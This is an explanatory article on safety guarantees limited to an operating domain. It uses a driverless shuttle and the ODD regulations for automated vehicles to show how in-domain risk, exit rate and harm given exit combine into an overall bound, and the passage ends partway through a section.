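# Safety guarantees that hold only inside a certified operating domain

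## What does a guarantee limited to an operating domain promise?

Engineers usually show that an automated system is safe under stated conditions rather than everywhere, and the resulting guarantee covers only those conditions. For example, suppose the developer of a driverless shuttle has tested it on dry roads at speeds below 50 km/h and concluded that the probability of an injury is at most one in ten million per hour of such driving. If snow covers the road halfway through a trip, the guarantee no longer applies, and it sets no limit on the passengers' risk of injury while the shuttle drives through the snow.

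Strictly, a guarantee limited to an operating domain promises nothing outside that domain. If a shuttle's guarantee excludes snow, the shuttle may still cope well with it, and the guaranteed risk figure would be roughly right, or the risk may be a thousand times higher. The developer's tests can't show which is true.

### Two bounds

Harm means the outcome that the guarantee limits, which here is an injury to anyone in or near the shuttle. The certified domain D is the set of states and conditions in which the safety evidence or proof is valid. An exit is a passage out of D, and the exit time τ is when this first happens. The horizon T is the length of operation that a guarantee covers, such as a ten-hour shift or ten years of service.

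Now write H for the moment of the first harm. The in-domain bound is the claim that, for every time t before the horizon,

P(H ≤ t + 1 hour and H < τ | H > t and τ > t) ≤ ε.

In words: if the shuttle has so far neither hurt anyone nor left D, then the probability that it hurts someone within the next hour, while still in D, is at most ε. The exit bound is a separate claim,

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ p,

which means that the probability of leaving D at any point up to the horizon is at most p. One can also express it through an exit rate, λ per hour.

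The in-domain bound applies only under the condition to the right of the bar. Once snow covers the road, τ has passed and the condition is false for every later t, so the inequality no longer applies, but it has not been violated. Two shuttles could have the same hardware and the same software for dry roads, yet respond differently when the snow begins. One slows down and stops in the next lay-by, while the other carries on at 45 km/h. Both satisfy the in-domain bound with the same ε and would earn the same certificate, but a passenger has good reason to care which one they ride in.

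The two shuttles differ in the harm given exit, q, which is an upper limit on the probability that one exit leads to harm. Neither bound includes q. Exits do happen, and the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) mention unpredicted events and system failures as causes. They also call for an assessment of how a system behaves during a breach.

The two bounds also need different evidence. Braking tests on a dry track provide evidence about ε, but they do not show whether a dispatcher will keep the shuttle in the depot when the forecast is bad, or how often it snows along the route, which the operator needs weather records to estimate.

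In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator first set a maximum failure probability and a domain of inputs. The developer then runs a statistical test on samples from that domain. If the system passes, it receives a certificate that its probability of failure over the domain stays within the limit. The certificate does not cover inputs from outside the domain. Levy and Perl leave those to a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the guarantee's assumptions still hold. They give extreme weather as an example of a condition that might trigger the monitor.

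In their case study of an emergency braking system, they compute total risk as a weighted sum over conditions such as glare and a scratched lens, where each weight reflects how often the system meets that condition. (The study is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real braking system.) An ε computed this way is valid only for a particular mix of conditions, even inside D. Suppose the shuttle spends 90% of its hours in good light, with a risk of one in ten million per hour, and 10% facing a low sun, with a risk of one in a million per hour. The average is about 1.9 in ten million. If the operator then moves the shuttle to a route that it drives only at sunset, the risk is about five times that average, though the shuttle has never left D.

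Developers can also improve ε by drawing D more tightly. Levy and Perl's test assumes that certain confidence scores of the network follow a normal distribution. Where they do not, one proposed remedy is to narrow the domain to a part where they do and flag the rest as uncertified. This is honest, but it worsens the exit bound because the system leaves a narrower domain more easily. A shuttle certified only for dry roads without pedestrians would have an excellent ε, but it would leave D as soon as it encountered a pedestrian.

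### Inside what?

Engineers use phrases like "inside D" to describe the system's physical state, the conditions around it, or the data that reach a learned component. A system can be inside D in one of these senses and outside it in another.

The physical state includes quantities such as speed and position. If the shuttle rolls downhill and reaches 52 km/h, it has left D even in clear weather. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists parameters of this kind for aircraft, such as altitude and angle of attack, separately from environmental ones such as wind and humidity. It adds a group for system health, since designers must state whether a system should still work after a sensor or an actuator fails. A shuttle with a broken brake circuit may therefore be outside D even on a dry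 road at 30 km/h.

The car industry calls the surrounding conditions the operational design domain (ODD), which the standards body SAE defines as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Each of these statements is true or false at a given time and place, and the system leaves its domain when one of them becomes false. The speed limit constrains the vehicle's own state rather than its surroundings, so an ODD can include both kinds of condition. The conditions also need not be physical. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can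 cross a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it by hospital policy at certain hours. When those hours begin, the robot is outside its domain and the guarantees that depend on the domain lapse, although neither the robot nor the corridor has changed.

The shuttle's pedestrian detector is a neural network trained on a finite collection of images. Engineers call a new image in-distribution if it comes from the same statistical distribution as the training images, and out-of-distribution if it does not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the in-distribution set and the ODD are in theory unrelated. A carnival procession on a dry road is inside the shuttle's ODD, but the costumes may resemble nothing in the training images. If the developer trained the detector partly on footage from a snowy city, images of snow are in-distribution,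 but the shuttle is still outside its ODD in a snowstorm because nobody has tested its brakes in those conditions.

The mismatch arises because people describe an ODD in terms of weather, road features and traffic, whereas a network receives pixels or point clouds. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats this difference as conceptual. It affects what a developer should do about a failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the developer should keep the car out of China. If the developer has collected too few pictures of a European sign, the right response is to collect more, because that sign is inside the ODD.

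A guarantee that relies on a learned component needs inputs that are both in-ODD and in-distribution, so *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the surrounding system to ensure that the component receives only such inputs. If the evidence for the shuttle's ε assumes working brakes, dry roads and familiar kinds of images, then D contains only situations with all three.

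### Declared and supported domains

Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". The applicant declares this domain, but the declaration does not establish that the evidence covers all of it.

Kaakai and colleagues give an example in which the domain specified for a learned component differs from both the domain where it operates and the domain its model covers. Designers specify the component for the take-off phase of flight, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the component might actually operate at speeds up to Mach 0.5, which is outside its specification. There are also too few data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the designers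 restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, even though the specification includes lower ones.

A gap of this sort is visible on a chart, but a missing parameter is harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fit every declared parameter but that the designers would have excluded if they had described the domain correctly. Suppose the shuttle's specification includes precipitation but not road surface temperature. On a clear, cold morning with black ice, every listed parameter is in range, and a monitor that checks only the list will report no problem. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* makes a correct and complete definition of the ODD a prerequisite for adequate training data, a requirement that is sensible but difficult to meet.

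Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, respond to the incompleteness of expert descriptions by deriving the domain from recorded data. Each recorded operating condition becomes an anchor point with an affinity function α_i, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new condition x to the whole set is

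α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)),

and x counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which they calibrate on data held back for the purpose. If a condition known to lie outside scores too high, the method shrinks the most influential affinity functions until it no longer does. They validated the approach on synthetic benchmarks and on one aviation case.

The method can find dependencies between parameters, such as landing speed and weather, that an expert would struggle to write down. But similarity to recorded conditions is evidence of safety only if someone has established that the system was safe in those conditions. The method also still can't detect the black ice if nobody recorded the road temperature.

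*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* uses a stricter definition, in which the ODD is the set of conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system. On this definition an unsafe condition cannot be inside the ODD, whatever the developer declared. Developers therefore can't simply write the ODD down and have to estimate where its boundary lies. For the in-domain bound, D is the part of the declared domain that the evidence supports. If the declared ODD is larger than D, it contains regions where no ε applies.

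### Safe relative to a model

Tests are one source of evidence, and mathematical proof is another. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme for AI systems that carry quantitative safety guarantees, ideally in the form of proofs. On their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system has a guarantee that three components produce together:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions;
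- a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

Formally, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the designers may not know which distribution is right. A specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For the shuttle, ψ might be the probability of harm in an hour, and the permissible range might run from 0 to ε.

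The specification must define harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition, though only as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the shuttle brakes late and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The late braking caused harm if earlier braking would have prevented the injury, but not if the pedestrian would have suffered the same injury whatever the shuttle did. An ε for harm can therefore be lower than a count of injuries would suggest, because it excludes injuries the shuttle could not have prevented.

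Some properties can be verified without a world model. For example, a verifier can show from the code alone that the speed controller never requests more than 50 km/h. But whether the shuttle ever exceeds 50 km/h depends on hills and brakes, and whether it injures anyone depends on much more. Claims about outcomes need a description of the world, so ψ(π, m) includes the world model m, though not the road itself.

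A vehicle's stopping distance illustrates this. Ignoring reaction time, it is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the world model assumes that μ is at least 0.7, a verifier can prove that the shuttle stops from 50 km/h within about 14 metres. On packed snow, μ might be 0.2, and the shuttle would then need about 49 metres. The proof's reasoning is valid, so rechecking it would reveal no error, but its premise about μ is false on snow.

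Real proofs have many such premises. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues verified an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The network that reads the sonar was too complex to include in the model, so they assumed that its errors stay within a limit. They made a similar assumption about how the vehicle responds to commands. Murky water can break the first assumption, and a strong current can break the second. The proof then no longer applies, but Ruchkin and colleagues stress that a broken assumption does not by itself mean that the mission is in danger. For example, if the vehicle has already detected an obstacle, it no longer matters whether the detector sometimes misses obstacles.

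Putting uncertainty into the model, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, helps with this problem where the designers know what they are unsure of, but it helps less with what they left out. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that well-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for missing variables or an incorrect model structure. For example, a model of the shuttle with no variable for friction could make excellent predictions all summer and poor ones once the roads turn slippery in winter.

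Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but making an assumption explicit doesn't protect anyone unless somebody checks it. They therefore require designers to represent the model's domain of applicability, along with their uncertainty about its parts, and they want the relevant aspects of the model to be open to audit or run-time monitoring. Their example is a self-driving car with monitors that check whether the assumptions about its operational design domain still hold. If the assumptions fail, the car switches to a backup system that has a smaller specification to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment.

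They go further when they discuss proofs from the laws of physics. They write that such a proof deserves confidence if the specification also requires the system to stay within the domains where the theories are known to be accurate. Staying in D then becomes part of what the verifier has to prove. For the shuttle, the verifier would have to prove that injuries are rare on dry roads and also bound the probability that the shuttle is still out when the snow arrives, so the world model would have to include the weather.

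## How do self-driving cars define and leave their operating domain?

Engineers must define a domain's limits before they can bound the chance of leaving it. For road vehicles, they specify these limits in the operational design domain (ODD), and regulators have made rules about what a vehicle must do when it reaches them.

### Writing the domain down

SAE defines the operational design domain (ODD) in its standard J3016, and *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the definition in full. It lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". The list is explicitly open-ended, so the definition does not settle which conditions an engineer has to write down.

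ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a catalogue of attributes in three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as road type, lane markings, junctions and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, fog, dust and light. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed. A short ODD for a car that drives itself on motorways might look like this:

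| Group | The system may drive only if |
|---|---|
| Scenery | the road is a motorway with a barrier between the two directions, visible lane markings and no roadworks |
| Environment | visibility is at least 200 m, rain is no more than moderate, and there is no snow or ice |
| Dynamic elements | there are no pedestrians or cyclists, and the car's own speed is at most 130 km/h |

Some of these conditions change at places shown on a map, such as the end of the motorway, while others, such as visibility, can change anywhere.

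Conditions can also depend on each other. Christensen and colleagues distinguish an ODD's parameters and their ranges, which they call its taxonomy, from the relations between those parameters, which they call its ontology. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. The table above includes no such relations, so it permits 130 km/h in 200 m of visibility as well as on a clear day. A cautious designer might lower the speed limit as visibility gets worse.

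### Who has to act at the boundary

J3016 also defines levels of automation, which differ in who has to respond when the ODD ends. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human is still driving. Under the UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, such systems never replace the driver, and the driver remains responsible. If fog comes down, the driver has to notice it and take over, whether or not the system gives a warning.

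From level 3 upwards, the driver may stop watching the road, because the system can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD. A level 3 system has to recognise that its ODD is ending and ask a person, whom J3016 calls the fallback-ready user, to take over. This person may be watching a film but has to be able to respond. A level 4 system can't count on anyone responding, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually a stable stop.

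J3016 does not require a level 3 system to reach that condition if the user ignores the request, but regulators have added that requirement. Under China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, for example, a level 3 system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

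The level of automation therefore affects q, the harm if the car leaves its domain, even when the car, the road and the fog are the same. At level 2, q depends on how quickly an attentive driver reacts. At level 3, it depends on how quickly a distracted driver reacts, with an automatic stop as a backup. At level 4, it depends only on the automatic stop.

### A planned exit

UN Regulation 157 has the most specific timing rules for level 3. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Since a 2022 amendment, it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. It distinguishes planned events, which the system knows about in advance, from unplanned events such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings.

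Suppose the car in the table is travelling at 130 km/h (about 36 metres per second) and its map shows that the motorway ends in 5 km. The car then leaves its operating domain as follows.

1. The system asks the driver to take over. It must do this early enough that the car would still stop before the end of the motorway if the driver never responded.
2. The system keeps driving while it waits. After 4 seconds at the latest, it has to make the warning more insistent.
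3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

The car covers 361 m during the 10 seconds of waiting and another 163 m while braking, so the request has to come at least 524 m before the end of the motorway. Braking at a gentler 2 m/s² increases that distance to nearly 690 m.

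If all this works, the system never drives outside its operating domain, because it either hands over to the driver or stops the car while still on the motorway. It leaves the domain only if something goes wrong, for example if the motorway ends a kilometre earlier than an outdated map shows.

But the procedure has its own risks. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Since the car is still inside its ODD, this risk belongs in ε, and a developer whose tests include no such stops has underestimated ε. A driver may also take over before becoming fully alert and crash five seconds later, when the automated system is already off. The safety specification has to state whether such a crash counts as harm, and excluding it will improve the developer's figures.

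### An unplanned exit

Suppose the same car enters a fog bank where its sensors reach only 50 m. The ODD requires 200 m, so the car has left the ODD before the system or the driver can respond. Under Regulation 157, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the fog. The request therefore depends on how reliably the car can recognise fog, and any delay adds to the time the car spends outside the ODD.

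The system must still give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. If the car kept its speed while waiting and then braked at 4 m/s², it would travel the same 524 m as before and take about 19 seconds. In the planned exit, the car covers this distance before the boundary, but in the fog it does so after the boundary, where the in-domain bound doesn't apply.

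A sensible system would slow down while it waits, which the regulation permits. Braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 50 m only from 72 km/h or less. Slowing from 130 to 72 km/h at that rate takes 4 seconds and 113 m. So unless it brakes harder, even a car that detects the fog instantly will travel over a hundred metres before it is slow enough to stop within the distance it can see.

Some changes in conditions don't call for a stop. The research institute behind Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car that has several ODDs, each with its own safety settings, and that passes from one to another when it starts to rain. A following distance that was safe a moment ago may no longer be. In a simple physical model, the safe gap between two cars at the same speed v is

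vt + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b),

where t is the rear car's reaction time, a is its braking rate and b is the braking rate of the car in front. At 100 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, and with a = 6 and b = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 30 m. If rain reduces these rates to 4 and 6 m/s², it becomes 46 m. A car that was following at 40 m is suddenly 6 m too close, although neither car has done anything.

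The Fraunhofer researchers derive two thresholds for this situation. One concerns whether the car can still brake hard enough to avoid a collision if the car in front makes an emergency stop, and the other concerns how long the car will take to become safe again. The system uses them to decide whether to keep driving or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. This seems better than stopping whenever it rains, since stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous, but it works only if the developer also has evidence for the rain settings. Without that evidence, the car has left D, even if it is nominally in a second ODD.

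### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two instruments, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

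Neither instrument takes effect immediately. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. Each country has to decide how much of the global regulation to put into its own law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

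Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft of the global regulation, sets out what an ODD description must contain:

- geographic limits;
- characteristics of the road, including its type, condition and speed limits;
- environmental conditions, including weather and lighting;
- dynamic elements such as other road users and traffic.

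These correspond closely to the groups in ISO 34503, but the rules have no common taxonomy that would make two manufacturers' descriptions comparable. In May 2026 the drafting group listed an ODD taxonomy among the topics that the original versions don't address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In its comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) praised the requirement to describe the ODD but asked for more assurance that vehicles operate only inside it. It suggested a standard signal to show whether a system is engaged and within its approved ODD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, saw no clear benefit in going beyond the ISO standard. It argued that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate. This is true for ε, but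 a manufacturer can also reduce its validation work by defining the ODD narrowly, which raises λ.

The UN texts use "mitigated risk condition" for what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. A British working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists the reasons for entering one, including leaving the ODD, a fault, a collision and a user who fails to take over. The rules still leave some difficult cases open, such as the car in the fog, where there is too little time for a safe handover. For a meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an amendment for systems that rely on a fallback user. It would require the system in such cases to go to a mitigated risk condition instead of handing over to someone who isn't ready.

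The definition of a successful fallback is also loose. Canada proposed listing a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space as possible end positions, though these are not equally safe. Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is needed. But SAE, in a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, pointed out that manufacturers don't have to report a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way to the stop. Estimating q requires data on both.

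### A number or a safety case?

None of these instruments sets an upper limit on the exit rate λ or requires a manufacturer to prove one. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation has no quantitative performance requirements. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. In March 2026, Japan's representative said that both UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

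The standards that the rules do state are hard to turn into numbers. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft doesn't define how to measure such a driver. The draft also says the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this means the probability of causing one must be zero, which the Alliance considers unachievable because sensors get blocked and cars take time to stop.

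The EU's existing rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), come closer. As adopted, they give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, which manufacturers may replace with another measure if they can justify it. But this criterion measures harm, not how often vehicles leave their operating domain, so a manufacturer could meet it with frequent harmless exits or rare dangerous ones.

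A manufacturer can include a bound on λ in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for one. The UN guidance under discussion, which is meant to help authorities interpret the rules without adding obligations, does not encourage this. In April 2026, the European Commission revised the passage on what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response, removing references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they used. Another proposal is more helpful because it would let assessors run confirmatory tests at the boundary of the ODD or outside it. Such tests provide evidence about q that tests inside the ODD cannot.

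Under a summer 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer might not have to modify the ODD when it deploys a car in a new area within the existing bounds, as long as it has considered the conditions there. This is reasonable for the written ODD, but both risk figures can still change. If the motorway car moves from a dry inland region to a foggy coast, λ may rise tenfold while the table stays the same.

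### The written domain and the real one

All these rules start from a description that people write, but Ryan and McDermid argue that a learned component has its own domain. In their example, an image-recognition network mistakes street art on a building for a bus, though the street could be entirely within an urban ODD. They also mention the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle's software kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. An engineer could tighten the ODD or collect more training data after each such case, but Ryan and McDermid think this would at best cover a few more cases and might create false confidence.

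Ryan and McDermid point out that fog and rain, which are hard for people, are not necessarily as hard for a neural network. An operational design domain (ODD) that excludes rain because people drive badly in it may therefore exclude conditions the system handles well and include others that it doesn't.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers examine the trained network to find its actual domain, and use the result to design monitors and other protections. Engineers would retrain the network only if a gap poses a severe risk and they have no better way to mitigate it, partly because retraining can move the boundary again and require an updated safety analysis. This is a position paper without experiments, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. The main difficulty is describing what is found inside the network in terms that a safety engineer can use, such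 as "cyclists seen from behind at dusk".

They also ask whether brief departures from the domain might be tolerable, and the answer affects what λ means. Suppose a detector stops detecting a pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second, twenty times an hour. If each lapse counts as an exit, λ is at least 20 per hour and q is very small. If only lapses longer than half a second count, λ may be close to zero, but each exit is more dangerous. Either convention is acceptable if the developer uses the same one for both λ and q, and if ε includes the risk from any lapses that don't count as exits.

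The conditions a car meets on the road can differ from both the written ODD and the data. The ODD in the table includes moderate rain at night. If the developer collected most of its data in summer, it may have only a few hours of driving in those conditions, while a customer who commutes in November spends hours in them every week. The evidence for ε hardly covers these trips, even though they are inside the ODD.

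Christensen and colleagues' method of deriving the ODD from recorded conditions is one way to bring the written domain closer to the data. It helps most with combinations of conditions. Suppose that the records include driving at 30 km/h in 50 m of visibility and at 130 km/h in 1,000 m. A list of ranges that covers both would also permit 130 km/h in 50 m of visibility, which nobody has recorded. Christensen and colleagues avoid this by using bell-shaped affinity functions,

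α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i)),

where x_i is the recorded condition and the matrix Σ_i determines how far its influence extends in each direction. If the widths are 20 km/h and 100 m, the dangerous combination is five widths from the nearer record, and its affinity is about four in a million. Any reasonable threshold would exclude it. Drawing the smallest convex shape around the records is a common alternative, but Christensen and colleagues note that it can enclose regions outside the true ODD.

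The method can produce false alarms, indicating that a car has left its ODD when it hasn't. Developers set the threshold by choosing what fraction of in-domain conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If that fraction is 1%, a car that checks once a minute could raise about 0.6 false alarms an hour. These alarms carry their own risks if each one triggers a request to the driver or a stop on the motorway. Christensen and colleagues' aviation case doesn't show how often false alarms would occur in a car.

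A domain derived this way also doesn't show how often the car met each condition. The method merges near-identical records before it draws the boundary, and although it keeps a count of them, the count doesn't affect the boundary's shape. A condition that the car met once therefore extends the domain as much as one it met ten thousand times. Even a perfect boundary of this kind would leave λ unknown, because λ depends on how often the car crosses the boundary on its trips.

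## How do the two bounds combine?

Anyone deciding whether to let the shuttle onto the road needs to know the probability that it injures someone by the end of its shift, whether or not it leaves its domain. The in-domain bound and the exit bound together put an upper limit on this probability, but neither does so alone.

Suppose the in-domain bound ε is one in ten million per hour, as before, the exit rate λ is one in 10,000 per hour, and the probability q of harm given an exit is one in 100. Engineers might get such numbers from proofs, tests or road records.

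### Adding the two bounds

If the shuttle injures someone during a shift of length T, the first injury happens either before the shuttle first leaves D or at some point from that moment on. It can't be both, so the probabilities add:

P(H ≤ T) = P(H ≤ T and H < τ) + P(H ≤ T and τ ≤ H).

In the second case, the shuttle has left D by time T. The probability that it leaves and then injures someone can't exceed the probability that it leaves, and so

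P(H ≤ T) ≤ P(H ≤ T and H < τ) + P(τ ≤ T).

This is the basic inequality. It holds for any system and any domain, and it doesn't assume that harm and exits are independent.

The in-domain bound limits the first term. To cause its first injury inside D during the fifth hour, the shuttle must get through four hours with no injury and no exit, and then injure someone within the next hour. That last step has probability at most ε, so the whole sequence does too. Adding these probabilities over all the hours of the shift gives at most εT.

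We can bound the second term the same way. We assume that whenever the shuttle is in D, the probability that it leaves within the next hour is at most λ, whatever has happened so far. Then P(τ ≤ T) is at most λT.

For a ten-hour shift, εT is one in a million and λT is one in a thousand. The total is at most 0.001001, and exits account for 99.9% of that bound. Making the shuttle ten times safer on dry roads would hardly change it.

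Ruchkin and colleagues use a version of this inequality in which the first term is zero. Their proof rules out a collision as long as its assumptions hold, so the probability that the assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the underwater vehicle's mission is safe. They also want the gap between those two probabilities to be as small as possible. For the shuttle, the gap may be very large because the basic inequality counts every exit as an injury.

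### Including the harm given exit

Most exits are harmless if the fallback is any good, and q takes this into account. Suppose there are m situations in which the shuttle can leave D, such as "snow begins at 40 km/h on a hill" or "a brake circuit fails at 20 km/h on the flat". Let e_i be the probability that the shuttle makes its first exit by time T in situation i without having hurt anyone, and let q_i be the probability that it then injures someone. The probability of an exit followed by harm is

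e_1 q_1 + e_2 q_2 + … + e_m q_m.

If every q_i is at most q, this sum is at most q(e_1 + … + e_m), which is at most q · P(τ ≤ T). The basic inequality therefore becomes

P(H ≤ T) ≤ εT + q · P(τ ≤ T) ≤ (ε + λq)T.

This step doesn't need independence either. The shuttle may well leave D most often in the situations where its fallback works worst. The sum still can't exceed q times the probability of an exit, because q is a limit for each situation separately. (If the situations form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.)

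For the ten-hour shift, harm inside D now contributes one in a million to the bound, and exits contribute ten in a million. The total of 11 in a million is about 90 times lower than the bound without q.

### When the shuttle returns to its domain

So far the shuttle has made at most one exit, and q has had to cover everything that happens between that exit and the end of the shift. In practice, the shuttle might stop for a short snow shower and carry on once the road is clear. If it returns to D after each exit that it survives, the total rate of harm is at most

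ε + λq = 0.1 in a million + 1 in a million = 1.1 in a million per hour.

Ten elevenths of this comes from exits. To see why the formula holds, count the exits that the shuttle makes before it first injures anyone. On average there are at most λT of them, and each leads to harm with probability at most q, so exits contribute at most λqT. This argument relies on four assumptions:

- The in-domain bound applies after each return just as it did before. It would not if an emergency stop had knocked a sensor out of alignment.
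- The exit rate also stays at or below λ after each return. Snow showers tend to come in groups, so a shuttle that sets off again between two showers may soon leave D again.
- The limit q applies to every exit, including the third one on a bad day.
- The exits are brief. The inequality would survive a long exit if q covered all of it, but a developer who measured q for a stop of two minutes can't use that value for two hours of driving in snow.

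The rate of 1.1 in a million is also an average over the shift. While the shuttle is on a dry road, the risk is at most one in ten million per hour, and when it leaves D, the risk jumps to as much as one in 100. The average is useful to someone who has to decide in the morning, before anyone knows whether it will snow.

With these numbers, improvements are worth very different amounts:

| Change | Harm inside D (per million hours) | Harm from exits (per million hours) | Total |
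|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Halve ε | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| Halve λ or q | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Narrow D so that ε halves but λ doubles | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.05 |

In the last row, the developer can put a better in-domain figure on the certificate even though the shuttle is nearly twice as dangerous.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) contains a similar sum. It approximates the rate of hazardous failures as

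λ_FC (1 − C) + λ_hw,

where λ_FC is the rate at which errors in the flight commands reach the actuators, C is the proportion of faults that a safety monitor catches, and λ_hw is the failure rate of the monitor's own hardware. Here 1 − C does the work of q. The target is fewer than one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours. If command errors occurred once in 100,000 hours, the monitor would have to catch more than 99% of them, even with hardware that never failed.

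### Counting only the trips that stay inside

One easy mistake in applying the inequality is to treat the probability of harm given that the system never left D, P(H ≤ T | τ > T), as the overall risk.

Suppose a shuttle never hurts anyone on dry roads, snow begins during three shifts in ten, and the shuttle always crashes and injures someone when it snows. The probability of harm is zero given that the shuttle never left D, but the overall probability is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 30%. The developer could still truthfully advertise "no injuries on any shift that stayed within the operating domain".

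This figure can even hide injuries that happen inside D. A collision usually damages the vehicle, and a shuttle with damaged brakes or sensors is outside D, so a shift with a collision is usually also a shift with an exit. If the developer discards all shifts with an exit, most collisions disappear from the record, including those on a dry road at noon. The in-domain bound counts a collision inside D whatever state the shuttle is in afterwards, because it depends only on what has happened up to a given moment.

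How a developer defines D can also make the figure zero. Suppose the definition requires the shuttle to stay at least half a metre from every pedestrian. The shuttle then can't hit a pedestrian without first leaving D, so the probability of hitting one given that it never left D is zero, even for a shuttle with no brakes, and so is the in-domain bound for such collisions. This is fine as long as the developer also reports λ and q, since a shuttle without brakes would have very bad values for both.

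### Averages in place of limits

The inequality requires a q that holds for every state in which an exit can occur, but a developer is more likely to have an average over typical driving.

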